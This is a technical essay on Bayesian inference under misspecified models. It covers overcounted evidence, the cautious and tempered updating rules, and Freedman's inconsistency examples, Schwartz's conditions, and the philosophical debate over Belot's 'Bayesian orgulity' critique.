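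The agent is overconfident, though. After a typical 100 draws, its log odds are 16.2 instead of 8.1, or odds of 11 million to 1 instead of 3,300 to 1. Overconfidence does the most damage when the agent decides when to stop drawing. Suppose it starts at even odds and stops once it is 99% sure. This happens when one colour is six balls ahead, after about 25 draws on average, and the agent is wrong 8% of the time. An agent that counted each draw once would wait for a lead of 12, which takes about 59 draws on average, and would be wrong 0.8% of the time.

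Double counting also gives the prior too little weight. An agent who gives the red urn one chance in a million should need about 170 draws to reach even odds, but an agent who counts each draw twice needs only about 85.

The agent settles on the right urn only because it double-counts both colours. Suppose instead that people repeat only the green results, and the agent cannot tell which reports are repeats. Ten typical draws from the red urn then produce six red reports and eight green ones. The log odds on red fall by 0.081 per draw, so the agent becomes certain of the green urn exactly as fast as it should have become certain of the red one.

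### Signals that depend on one another

Repeated reports also make the signals depend on one another, which the theorems for i.i.d. signals don't allow. Shalizi replaces independence with a weaker assumption, that the log-likelihood per signal settles down to a limit for each hypothesis. With some further conditions on the prior, the log of the posterior density at a hypothesis then changes, per signal, by

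smallest divergence rate − the hypothesis's own divergence rate

The divergence rate is the long-run relative entropy per signal from the truth to the hypothesis. When the coin is fair and the hypothesis is a bias of 0.7, the formula gives 0.020 − 0.087 = −0.067, as before.

Shalizi's main example is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in runs of even length. People drawing from an urn that is half red and half green would produce it if they reported one 0 for each red ball and two 1s for each green ball. The agent considers hypotheses in which the next report can depend on any finite number of earlier reports and no report is ever impossible. Every such hypothesis is false, because it gives some probability to a single 1 between two 0s.

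Hypotheses with longer memories can come arbitrarily close to the truth, so each one eventually becomes less probable than a better one. The agent's predictions still converge to the true probabilities, but the agent never correctly answers whether a lone green report is possible.

If the hypotheses can't come arbitrarily close to the truth, the smallest divergence rate among them limits how inaccurate the predictions can eventually be. For the agent who settles on a bias of 0.4, Shalizi's bound implies that its probability of heads will eventually be within about 14 percentage points of the truth, and the actual error is 10 points.

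### Averaging wrong hypotheses

If an agent gave equal weight to biases of 0.4 and 0.6, it would correctly predict heads with probability 0.5, even though both hypotheses are wrong. Shalizi points out that, under many scoring rules, an average of several models does at least as well as the models do on average, and that the gain is larger when their errors differ. A Bayesian agent loses this advantage as it becomes certain of one hypothesis.

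Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a rule that keeps it. After each signal, the agent moves only part of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian one:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update

The weight γ shrinks as signals accumulate, for example as 1/n. Bervoets and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions then converge to the *mixture* of its hypotheses that is closest to the truth in relative entropy. With biases of 0.4 and 0.7, the agent ends up assigning probability 2/3 to 0.4 and 1/3 to 0.7, so it correctly gives heads a probability of 1/2. With biases of 0.4 and 0.6, it settles at 1/2 on each instead of swinging between them forever.

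Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a coin's chance of heads is 0.4 rather than 0.7, but the coin is fair. Bayes' rule moves this belief to 83.7% after a head and 94.7% after a tail, which average 89.2%, slightly less than 90%. If the agent moves only a small fraction of the way to the Bayesian update after each toss, the randomness averages out over many tosses and its belief drifts down towards 2/3. A Bayesian agent moves the whole way, which multiplies the odds on 0.7 by 7/4 after a head and by 1/2 after a tail. The average of these factors is above 1, but the average of their logarithms is below zero, so over many tosses the odds on 0.7 shrink towards zero.

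Bervoets and colleagues note that the same mathematics describes an investor who wants the fastest long-run growth and divides their wealth among several assets in fixed proportions. In this analogy, a Bayesian buys the assets once and never rebalances, so the best single asset eventually makes up almost the whole portfolio.

### What the cautious rule gives up

The cautious rule does badly when the agent cares about the state and its hypotheses, though wrong, point in the right direction. In the example of doubled reports from the red urn, the cautious agent would never get beyond 76% confidence in red. Bervoets and colleagues consider a signal with a true probability of 2/3. If the agent thinks this probability is 9/10 in the true state and 1/10 in the other, Bayes' rule leads to the truth, but the cautious rule stops at probability 17/24 on the true state. If the agent swaps the two probabilities,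 Bayes' rule makes it certain of the wrong state, while the cautious rule leaves it with probability 7/24 on the true one.

It also learns slowly when the model is right. Each update keeps at least a fraction 1 − γ of the old belief in every hypothesis. If γ is 1/2 for the first signal, 1/3 for the second and so on, a false hypothesis still has at least 1/(n + 1) of its prior probability after n signals. After 1,000 tosses of a coin whose bias really is 0.4, the agent would still give 0.7 a probability of at least 0.0005, whereas a Bayesian would typically give it about e^(−192). Learning cannot be exponentially fast under any version of the rule in which γ shrinks to zero.

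### Tempering the likelihood

Another way to be cautious is to raise each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. Statisticians call the result a generalised or tempered posterior. Bervoets and colleagues cite recent work by Peter Grünwald and co-authors that recommends this method to correct inconsistent Bayesian inference.

Tempering multiplies every log-likelihood ratio by η. When reports are doubled, η = ½ exactly restores the log odds that the agent would have had from counting each draw once. But when there are finitely many hypotheses, a fixed η can't change which one the agent becomes certain of. An agent who allows 0.4 and 0.7 still becomes certain of 0.4, at a rate of 0.067η, and one who hears only the green results twice still becomes certain of the wrong urn. Bervoets and colleagues likewise conclude that the tempered rule converges to the same belief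 as Bayes' rule.

So tempering can help an agent that has overcounted all its evidence by about the same factor and roughly knows that factor. The cautious rule helps if a mixture of the hypotheses predicts better than any single one.

### Adding hypotheses instead

The results of Bervoets and colleagues also suggest a reason to keep Bayes' rule. Their cautious agent eventually makes the same predictions as a Bayesian who considers all mixtures of the original hypotheses, provided the Bayesian's prior gives some probability to mixtures near the best one. For the coin, this means allowing every bias from 0.4 to 0.7. The Bayesian would then learn that the coin is fair, and its posterior would show how precisely it knew the bias.

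Over 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, an agent with a uniform prior over all biases has an expected excess loss of only about 2.7 nats, compared with about 21 for the agent who allows only 0.4 and 0.7. The extra hypotheses don't need much prior probability. If the agent gives 49% each to 0.4 and 0.7 and spreads the remaining 2% evenly over all biases, the hypotheses sharing that 2% together become more probable than 0.4 after about 285 tosses that split evenly between heads and tails.

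The same approach works for doubled reports. Suppose the agent gives a 1% prior probability to the second report being a copy of the first. Independent reports would disagree 48% of the time, but these never do, so copying becomes the more probable explanation after only about seven draws. The agent then learns about the urn at the correct rate.

This works only if the agent has thought of the right kind of error. Bervoets and colleagues suggest that their rule could help reveal that an error exists. If the hypotheses have different signal distributions and one of them is true, a cautious agent's belief should converge to certainty, so a belief that stays near 2/3 after very many tosses is a sign that none of them is true. They also argue that the full set of hypotheses may be too hard to compute with, so an agent might deliberately use a simple set whose mixtures come close enough to the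 truth.

A larger set of hypotheses can also make the state impossible to identify, as with the sensor whose reports could have any long-run frequency in either state. This is a good reason to add hypotheses about specific errors, such as copied reports, before allowing for every possible error.

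## Infinitely many hypotheses: when the truth is allowed for and still missed

An agent whose prior leaves out the truth can avoid that error by using a prior that leaves out nothing, provided only finitely many signals are possible, as with a coin or a die. *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman, 1963) proves that in this setting the posterior closes in on the true distribution as long as every neighbourhood of that distribution has positive prior probability. The paper also shows that such a prior can fail completely when infinitely many signals are possible.

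Suppose each signal is a positive whole number, such as the number of attempts an engine needs before it starts. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) compares this to rolling a die with infinitely many faces. A hypothesis is then a probability distribution over the positive whole numbers. Two distributions are close in the ordinary sense if no set of numbers is much more probable under one than under the other.

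In Freedman's example, the truth is a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, and the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it. Yet on almost every sequence of signals, the agent becomes certain of the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. If the parameter is the chance that each attempt succeeds, the agent comes to believe that success takes 4/3 attempts on average, when it actually takes four.

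### How the neighbours of the truth lose

In a simplified version of the example, let P be the true distribution and Q the false one. The number k has probability (1/4)(3/4)^(k−1) under P and (3/4)(1/4)^(k−1) under Q, so a signal of k multiplies the odds on P against Q by 3^(k−2). Signals from P average 4, so D(P||Q) is 2 ln 3, or about 2.2 nats. If the agent had only these two hypotheses, the odds on the truth would typically grow ninefold with every signal.

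The agent gives Q a probability of ½ and P itself a probability of zero. It spreads the other ½ over the distributions P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, where P_m is P with all numbers above m removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to 1. These distributions get closer to P as m grows. The probability of any set of numbers under P₂₀ is within 0.32 percentage points of its probability under P. But a single signal above m rules out P_m, and P will eventually produce one, so the relative entropy D(P||P_m) is infinite for every m.

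After n signals, the surviving hypotheses are Q and every P_m with m at least as large as the largest signal so far. The surviving P_m fit the data better than Q by about 2.2n nats. Whether that is enough depends on how little prior probability they started with, which the table expresses in nats for two different ways of spreading the ½:

| Signals | Evidence against Q | Median largest signal | Prior handicap, weights ∝ 1/2^m | Prior handicap, weights ∝ e^(−2^m) |
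|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 10 | 7 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 220 | 18 | 12 | 262,144 |
| 1,000 | 2,200 | 26 | 18 | 67 million |

With the first set of weights, the evidence soon outweighs the handicap, and the agent's belief converges to P. With the second, the agent becomes certain of Q, because the handicap grows faster than the evidence. The largest of n signals grows roughly like ln n/ln(4/3), so this handicap grows roughly like n^2.4, while the evidence grows in proportion to n. The two priors allow exactly the same hypotheses and give positive probability to the same neighbourhoods of the truth.

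The same failure can occur when every neighbour of P gives every number a positive probability. Suppose each neighbour matches P up to m and gives larger numbers k probabilities proportional to e^(−(4/3)^k). Each k above m then adds about 1/3 of a nat to the relative entropy, so the total is infinite. Each neighbour still loses to Q eventually, so its odds against Q have an upper limit. If the agent's prior for each neighbour is small enough given that limit, all the neighbours together also lose to Q.

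Freedman proved that if the truth gives positive probability to infinitely many numbers, then for any false distribution there is a prior that covers every neighbourhood of the truth and still leads the agent to the false distribution. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) sketches his original construction, which uses two sequences of hypotheses, one approaching the truth and the other approaching the false distribution. Freedman explains that the agent has seen only finitely many of the numbers but must draw conclusions about all of them, and that disaster follows if the prior has "a serious prejudice about the shape of the tails".

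With finitely many possible signals, there are no tails, and any distribution close enough to the truth gives each signal that can occur nearly its true probability, so its relative entropy from the truth is also small. With infinitely many, an agent can be correctly specified when closeness is measured in the ordinary way but misspecified when it is measured by relative entropy. Q is then the closest hypothesis in relative entropy, at 2.2 nats from the truth, and the agent with the second set of weights ends up at Q, as Berk's theorem would suggest.

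### Schwartz's two conditions

Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, gives conditions that rule out such failures. Take any neighbourhood of the true distribution P. The agent's belief in everything outside it falls to zero on almost every sequence if

- for every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of distributions R with D(P||R) < ε, and
- there is a test that can distinguish P from all the distributions outside the neighbourhood, with error probabilities that fall exponentially.

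To see why, suppose we divide the likelihood of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the truth. The posterior probability of the region outside the neighbourhood is then a fraction. Its denominator is the prior-weighted average of these ratios over all hypotheses, and its numerator is the same average with the ratios inside the neighbourhood set to zero.

The relative-entropy condition keeps the denominator from shrinking too fast. Let w be the prior probability of the distributions within ε of the truth. By the law of large numbers, the likelihood ratio of each of them eventually stays above e^(−εn). Fatou's lemma, a standard result about limits of averages, extends this to the whole set, so the denominator eventually stays above w·e^(−εn).

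The test lets us show that the numerator shrinks exponentially. Suppose the test's error probabilities are at most e^(−cn). Average the numerator over samples from P, counting it as zero whenever the test rejects P. As with the urns, a sample's probability under the truth times its likelihood ratio is its probability under the rival, so this average is at most the chance that the outside distributions produce a sample the test accepts as coming from P. That chance is at most e^(−cn). By Markov's inequality, the probability that the test accepts P and the numerator exceeds e^(−cn/2) is at most e^(−cn/2). These bounds have a finite sum over n, so on almost every sequence from P this happens only finitely often. The test also wrongly rejects P only finitely often, so the numerator eventually stays below e^(−cn/2).

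The posterior probability of the outside region is therefore eventually below

e^(−(c/2 − ε)n)/w

and the agent's doubts fall exponentially, because the first condition holds for every ε and so for one smaller than c/2.

Schwartz shows that the second condition holds if, for some fixed number of signals k, there is a test that is wrong less than one time in eight whichever distribution is true. The agent can split a long sample into blocks of k signals, run the test on each, and take the majority verdict. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority verdict of m blocks is wrong with probability at most e^(−0.28m). For whole-number signals, such a test always exists, because the agent can compare the observed frequencies of the first few numbers with their true probabilities. So Freedman's examples must violate the condition on the prior. In the simplified example, no hypothesis with positive probability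 is within 2.2 nats of the truth.

The agent can fix this with a small change to the prior, moving 1% of the prior probability from the P_m and spreading it evenly over all geometric distributions. Those with parameters near 1/4 are close to P in relative entropy, so the condition holds. With typical signals, the added distributions are together more probable than Q after three signals. But if the truth isn't geometric, adding them may not help.

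Schwartz's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The agent with weights proportional to 1/2^m violates it and still learns the truth. Kleijn gives an example in which no prior can satisfy it. The signals come from an interval of length 1 whose location is unknown, and any two locations are infinitely far apart in relative entropy because each allows signals that the other excludes. Yet the posterior converges to the truth. If the signals are uniform on the interval, the locations that remain possible after n signals span about 2/n on average.

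The same failure can occur with a single parameter. In one of Schwartz's examples, a number θ between 0 and ½ describes the distribution of a signal between 0 and 1. The distribution is uniform if θ is zero and almost uniform if θ is small but positive, except that a signal z below θ then has a density of only e^(−1/(z + θ²)). When the signals are really uniform, those below θ contribute an average of ln((1 + θ)/θ) nats per signal to the evidence against that θ. This average is 2.4 nats when θ is 0.1 and 4.6 when θ is 0.01, and it grows without limit as θ approaches zero. Very small values of θ are therefore further from the truth in relative entropy than somewhat larger ones. An agent with a uniform prior on θ still learns that θ is zero, but one whose prior density falls very steeply as θ approaches zero, for example in proportion to e^(−1/θ²), moves away from the truth.

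### A prior that works for every truth

Freedman also found priors that lead to the truth whatever distribution over the whole numbers is true. Diaconis and Freedman explain the simplest one as breaking a stick of length 1. The first piece is a random fraction of the stick, uniform between 0 and 1, and its length is the probability of the number 1. The second piece is a random fraction of what remains, and its length is the probability of the number 2. This continues forever, with all the fractions independent.

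This turns the infinite die into a series of coins of unknown bias. The first coin determines whether a signal is 1 or something larger, the second determines whether a signal larger than 1 is 2 or something larger, and so on. Because the agent's beliefs about the coins are independent, a surprisingly large signal can't overturn what it has learned about small ones. After 1,000 signals of which 250 are 1s, its estimate of the probability of a 1 is 251/1,002, whatever the other 750 signals were.

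An agent with definite opinions about, say, the first hundred numbers can keep those opinions, provided they don't exclude anything, and use stick-breaking for the remaining numbers. Freedman shows that such priors can approximate any prior.

### What Doob's theorem leaves out

The agent who ends up certain of Q was sure at the start that it would learn the truth. This follows from a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949. If the signals identify the hypothesis and some mild technical conditions hold, the posterior converges to the truth for every true distribution outside a set of prior probability zero. The theorem extends Savage's result from a finite list of states to almost any model.

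Schwartz's paper includes a short proof. Under the agent's own beliefs, its estimates form a martingale, and a martingale with bounded variance converges. The limit is the estimate the agent would make after seeing the entire infinite sequence. Identification means that the entire sequence reveals the true distribution, so the limit is the truth, except on a set of sequences to which the agent gives probability zero.

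In the simplified example, the exception includes P. The agent is certain that the truth is Q or one of the P_m, and if it is, the agent will find it. Doob's theorem holds for this agent, but it doesn't cover the case where the signals come from P.

According to Freedman, Doob's result is completely satisfactory if nature picks the distribution at random by a known procedure and the agent uses that procedure as its prior. If the distribution is fixed and the prior is only a convenient way to calculate estimates, it matters which distributions are in the exceptional set.

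### Failures with ordinary priors

One objection to Freedman's example was that nobody would use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman concede that Freedman built the 1963 priors "with malice aforethought", but offer examples closer to statistical practice.

Suppose an agent repeatedly measures a length, and the errors have an unknown distribution that is symmetric around zero. The agent puts a normal prior on the length. For the errors, it uses a symmetric version of the *Dirichlet prior*, a standard prior for unknown distributions, and centres it on a guess that the errors follow a Cauchy distribution. Diaconis and Freedman prove that for some error distributions with three peaks, the tallest at zero, the agent's estimate doesn't converge to the true length. In large samples, the estimate is too high by a fixed amount about half the time and too low by the same amount the other half. The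 mean or median of the measurements would converge to the true length.

This happens because, in these cases, the agent behaves almost as if it had assumed Cauchy errors from the start. If it had wrongly assumed normal errors, it would still have reached the true length, which minimises the average squared distance to the measurements. Assuming Cauchy errors leads it to minimise the average of ln(1 + distance²) instead, and this average can be lowest at two points, one on either side of the true length. For example, if errors cluster tightly around −5, 0 and 5 in proportions of 40%, 20% and 40%, an agent that assumed Cauchy errors with a scale of 1 would end up about 4.8 units too high or too low. Both values fit equally well, so its belief swings between them, like that of the agent who allowed only biases of 0.4 and 0.6 for a fair coin.

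Diaconis and Freedman argue that the same agent does learn the length if the error density has a single peak, as most people would expect of measurement errors. But they also report that mixing a Dirichlet prior with a single long-tailed distribution can cause inconsistency when the signals are whole numbers. Such mixtures resemble the priors that Harold Jeffreys proposed for testing hypotheses.

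### Two meanings of "almost always"

How common these failures are depends on which exceptions count as negligible. Usually, exceptions are negligible if they have probability zero. Topology has another standard, which doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities. A set of infinite sequences of coin tosses is *nowhere dense* if every finite run of tosses can be extended to a longer finite run with which no sequence in the set begins. A *meagre* set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Topologists treat meagre sets as negligible and call whatever lies outside a meagre set typical.

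The two standards can disagree completely. If a coin is fair, the sequences in which the frequency of heads converges to ½ have a combined probability of 1, but they form a meagre set. Meagre sets can be defined by a game in which two players take turns extending a sequence by as many tosses as they like. A set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always keeps the final sequence out of it. In this case, the second player can add enough heads at every turn to push the frequency of heads above 90%, so it does not converge to ½.

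In 1965, Freedman used the topological standard to show that, when signals are whole numbers, the agent learns the truth only for a meagre set of pairs of a true distribution and a prior. In this sense, almost every prior fails for almost every truth. Kleijn thinks the only justified conclusion is that the prior must meet a further condition, and Schwartz had already found one. This seems right as advice to statisticians, who choose their priors rather than drawing them at random.

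### Belot's objection

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), the philosopher Gordon Belot (2013) argues instead that theorems like Doob's are a liability for Bayesianism, because they require agents to be certain of success even at tasks where failure is typical.

Belot's main case concerns a question about a whole infinite sequence, such as whether a coin will ever stop landing heads. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the coin is fair and will stay fair. Otherwise, it is fair until it breaks, with a 10% chance of breaking before each toss, and then lands tails forever. Now suppose that heads come up only on tosses 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on, doubling each time:

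| After toss | Odds that heads will stop |
|---|---|
| 19 | 33 to 1 for |
| 20 | 8 to 1 against |
| 39 | 12,000 to 1 for |
| 40 | 68 to 1 against |
| 79 | 1.5 billion to 1 for |
| 80 | 4,600 to 1 against |

Every long run of tails convinces the agent that the coin has broken, until the next head proves that it hasn't. The agent never settles on the correct answer, that heads will keep appearing.

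Belot calls a prior *open-minded* about such a question if, whatever the agent has seen, more data could move its probability to ½ or above, and other data could move it below ½. For any open-minded prior, the sequences that make the agent keep changing its mind forever are topologically typical. In the game, the second player can always add enough tails to make the agent believe that heads will stop, and then enough heads to change its mind. Yet the agent gives the set of all these sequences a probability of zero.

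The agent can't fix this by adjusting its prior. It could give the doubling pattern 1% of its prior probability, but it would still fail on other patterns. Belot proves that every prior fails on infinitely many sequences. In Freedman's problem, by contrast, a stick-breaking prior succeeds for every true distribution.

Belot acknowledges that non-Bayesian methods fail on such questions too, but objects that Bayesians can't admit any chance of failing. An agent might reasonably prefer a certain prior while suspecting that it will fail, yet according to Bayesianism this combination is incoherent.

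Belot argues that a Bayesian can't dismiss the troublesome sequences as sceptical scenarios in the usual sense, like the idea that the world is a dream, because observation eventually rules out every false sequence in this problem. Forbidding open-minded priors would also be strange, because someone studying a physical system that may be chaotic or periodic shouldn't have to believe that some finite set of data could settle the matter for good.

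A related result applies to every Bayesian forecaster, open-minded or not. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, it snows on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Bayesian forecasters are certain that they will be calibrated in the long run, but Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* shows that they fail on a topologically typical set of sequences. For example, any forecaster would be miscalibrated if it snowed exactly on the days when the forecast was below 50%.

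### Does topological size matter?

In the most direct reply to Belot's criticism, *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and co-authors argue that his topological conditions are self-defeating as a standard of modesty, because they require extreme prior opinions about matters such as long-run frequencies. In a topologically typical sequence of tosses, the frequency of heads keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1. An agent who had to treat typical sets as probable would therefore be certain, before the first toss, that the frequency would never settle down. Cisewski and colleagues propose a different standard of modesty, under which people with rival opinions should be able to resolve their disputes by responding to new facts.

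This is a strong argument against using topology as a guide to probability. Belot notes that every prior gives probability zero to some topologically typical set, so no agent could follow such a guide consistently. But Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think the argument rests on a misreading of Belot, who doesn't endorse such strong conditions. They build a better version of the objection on an argument by Bruno de Finetti, who opposed making *countable additivity* compulsory. This is the rule that the probability of a countable collection of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. It prevents an agent from treating all whole numbers as equally probable, which de Finetti thought reasonable. Similarly, one can object to a theory that forbids any doubt about long-run success without claiming that anyone is obliged to have such doubts.

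Read this way, the objection hardly depends on topology. It requires only one sequence on which the agent would fail and to which a reasonable person might give some probability. But this also weakens the objection somewhat, because the agent can give that sequence a positive probability and will then succeed on it. The agent can't, however, doubt its success in general without having some particular failure in mind.

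Brian Skyrms had already defended the agent's certainty in 1984. Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* presents his argument that it makes no sense for the agent to ask why the truth should lie outside the set of probability zero, since the probability is the agent's own degree of belief. This shows that the agent is consistent, but it doesn't answer Belot's complaint that consistency demands so much confidence.

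### Changing the rules of probability

Other replies accept that there is a problem and change the Bayesian framework. Zaffora Blando's paper summarises several of them.

Simon Huttegger proposes using metric Boolean algebras to avoid distinctions that only infinitely many observations could reveal. In such an algebra, two events count as the same if they differ only by a set of probability zero, so the set of failures counts as an impossible event. This suits the idea that real agents make only finitely many observations. However, the agent's own probabilities determine which events are merged, so a critic could say that this builds the agent's confidence into the description of the problem.

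Brian Weatherson recommends *imprecise* probabilities, which represent an agent's opinion by a set of priors instead of a single one. Each prior in the set still assigns probability 1 to its own success, but it may give positive probability to sequences on which another would fail. In the coin example, the set could include a prior that gives the doubling pattern positive probability. The agent would then not be certain that the original prior will succeed. However, the agent's opinion may remain vague, because data can leave the priors in a set far apart.

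Adam Elga, and later Nielsen and Stewart, suggest dropping countable additivity and requiring only that probabilities add up over finitely many events. The proofs of the convergence theorems then no longer work, and an agent can coherently give positive probability to its own failure to converge to the truth. But Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) find in *Deceptive Credences* that the modest opinions proposed by Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart can lead the agent to become certain of something false.

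For example, an agent might give a 50% chance to a coin being fair and a 50% chance to it landing heads 60% of the time until it breaks, after which it always lands tails. The agent is certain that a coin of the second kind will break eventually, but gives zero probability to it breaking on any particular toss, which countable additivity would forbid. So however many tails in a row the agent sees, it never suspects that the coin has already broken. Each tail multiplies the odds that the coin is fair by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, so a hundred in a row multiply them by about five billion. If the coin isn't fair, the agent will end up certain that it is. The agent knows this in advance, so it foresees a 50% chance of becoming certain of a falsehood, yet still plans to update this way. Gong and colleagues conclude that such opinions aren't modest. Dropping countable additivity lets the agent admit that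 it may fail, but that is of little use when it also helps cause the failure.

### Which questions cause trouble?

Zaffora Blando keeps the standard framework and asks for which questions success is typical in both the topological and the probabilistic sense. Several classes of questions are close to continuous, which means roughly that a long enough finite part of the sequence nearly settles the answer. On these questions, Bayesian agents succeed with probability 1 and also on a topologically typical set of sequences. But every sufficiently complex class contains questions on which success is topologically rare.

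For example, an agent might ask whether a coin will ever land heads a hundred times in a row. If its prior allows every finite sequence of tosses, it will learn the answer on a typical infinite sequence, because that sequence contains such a run and the agent will eventually see it. It is harder to learn whether, after some toss, the coin will never land heads again, because no finite number of tosses can prove either answer. An agent that only wants to predict the next thousand tosses doesn't need to answer that kind of question.
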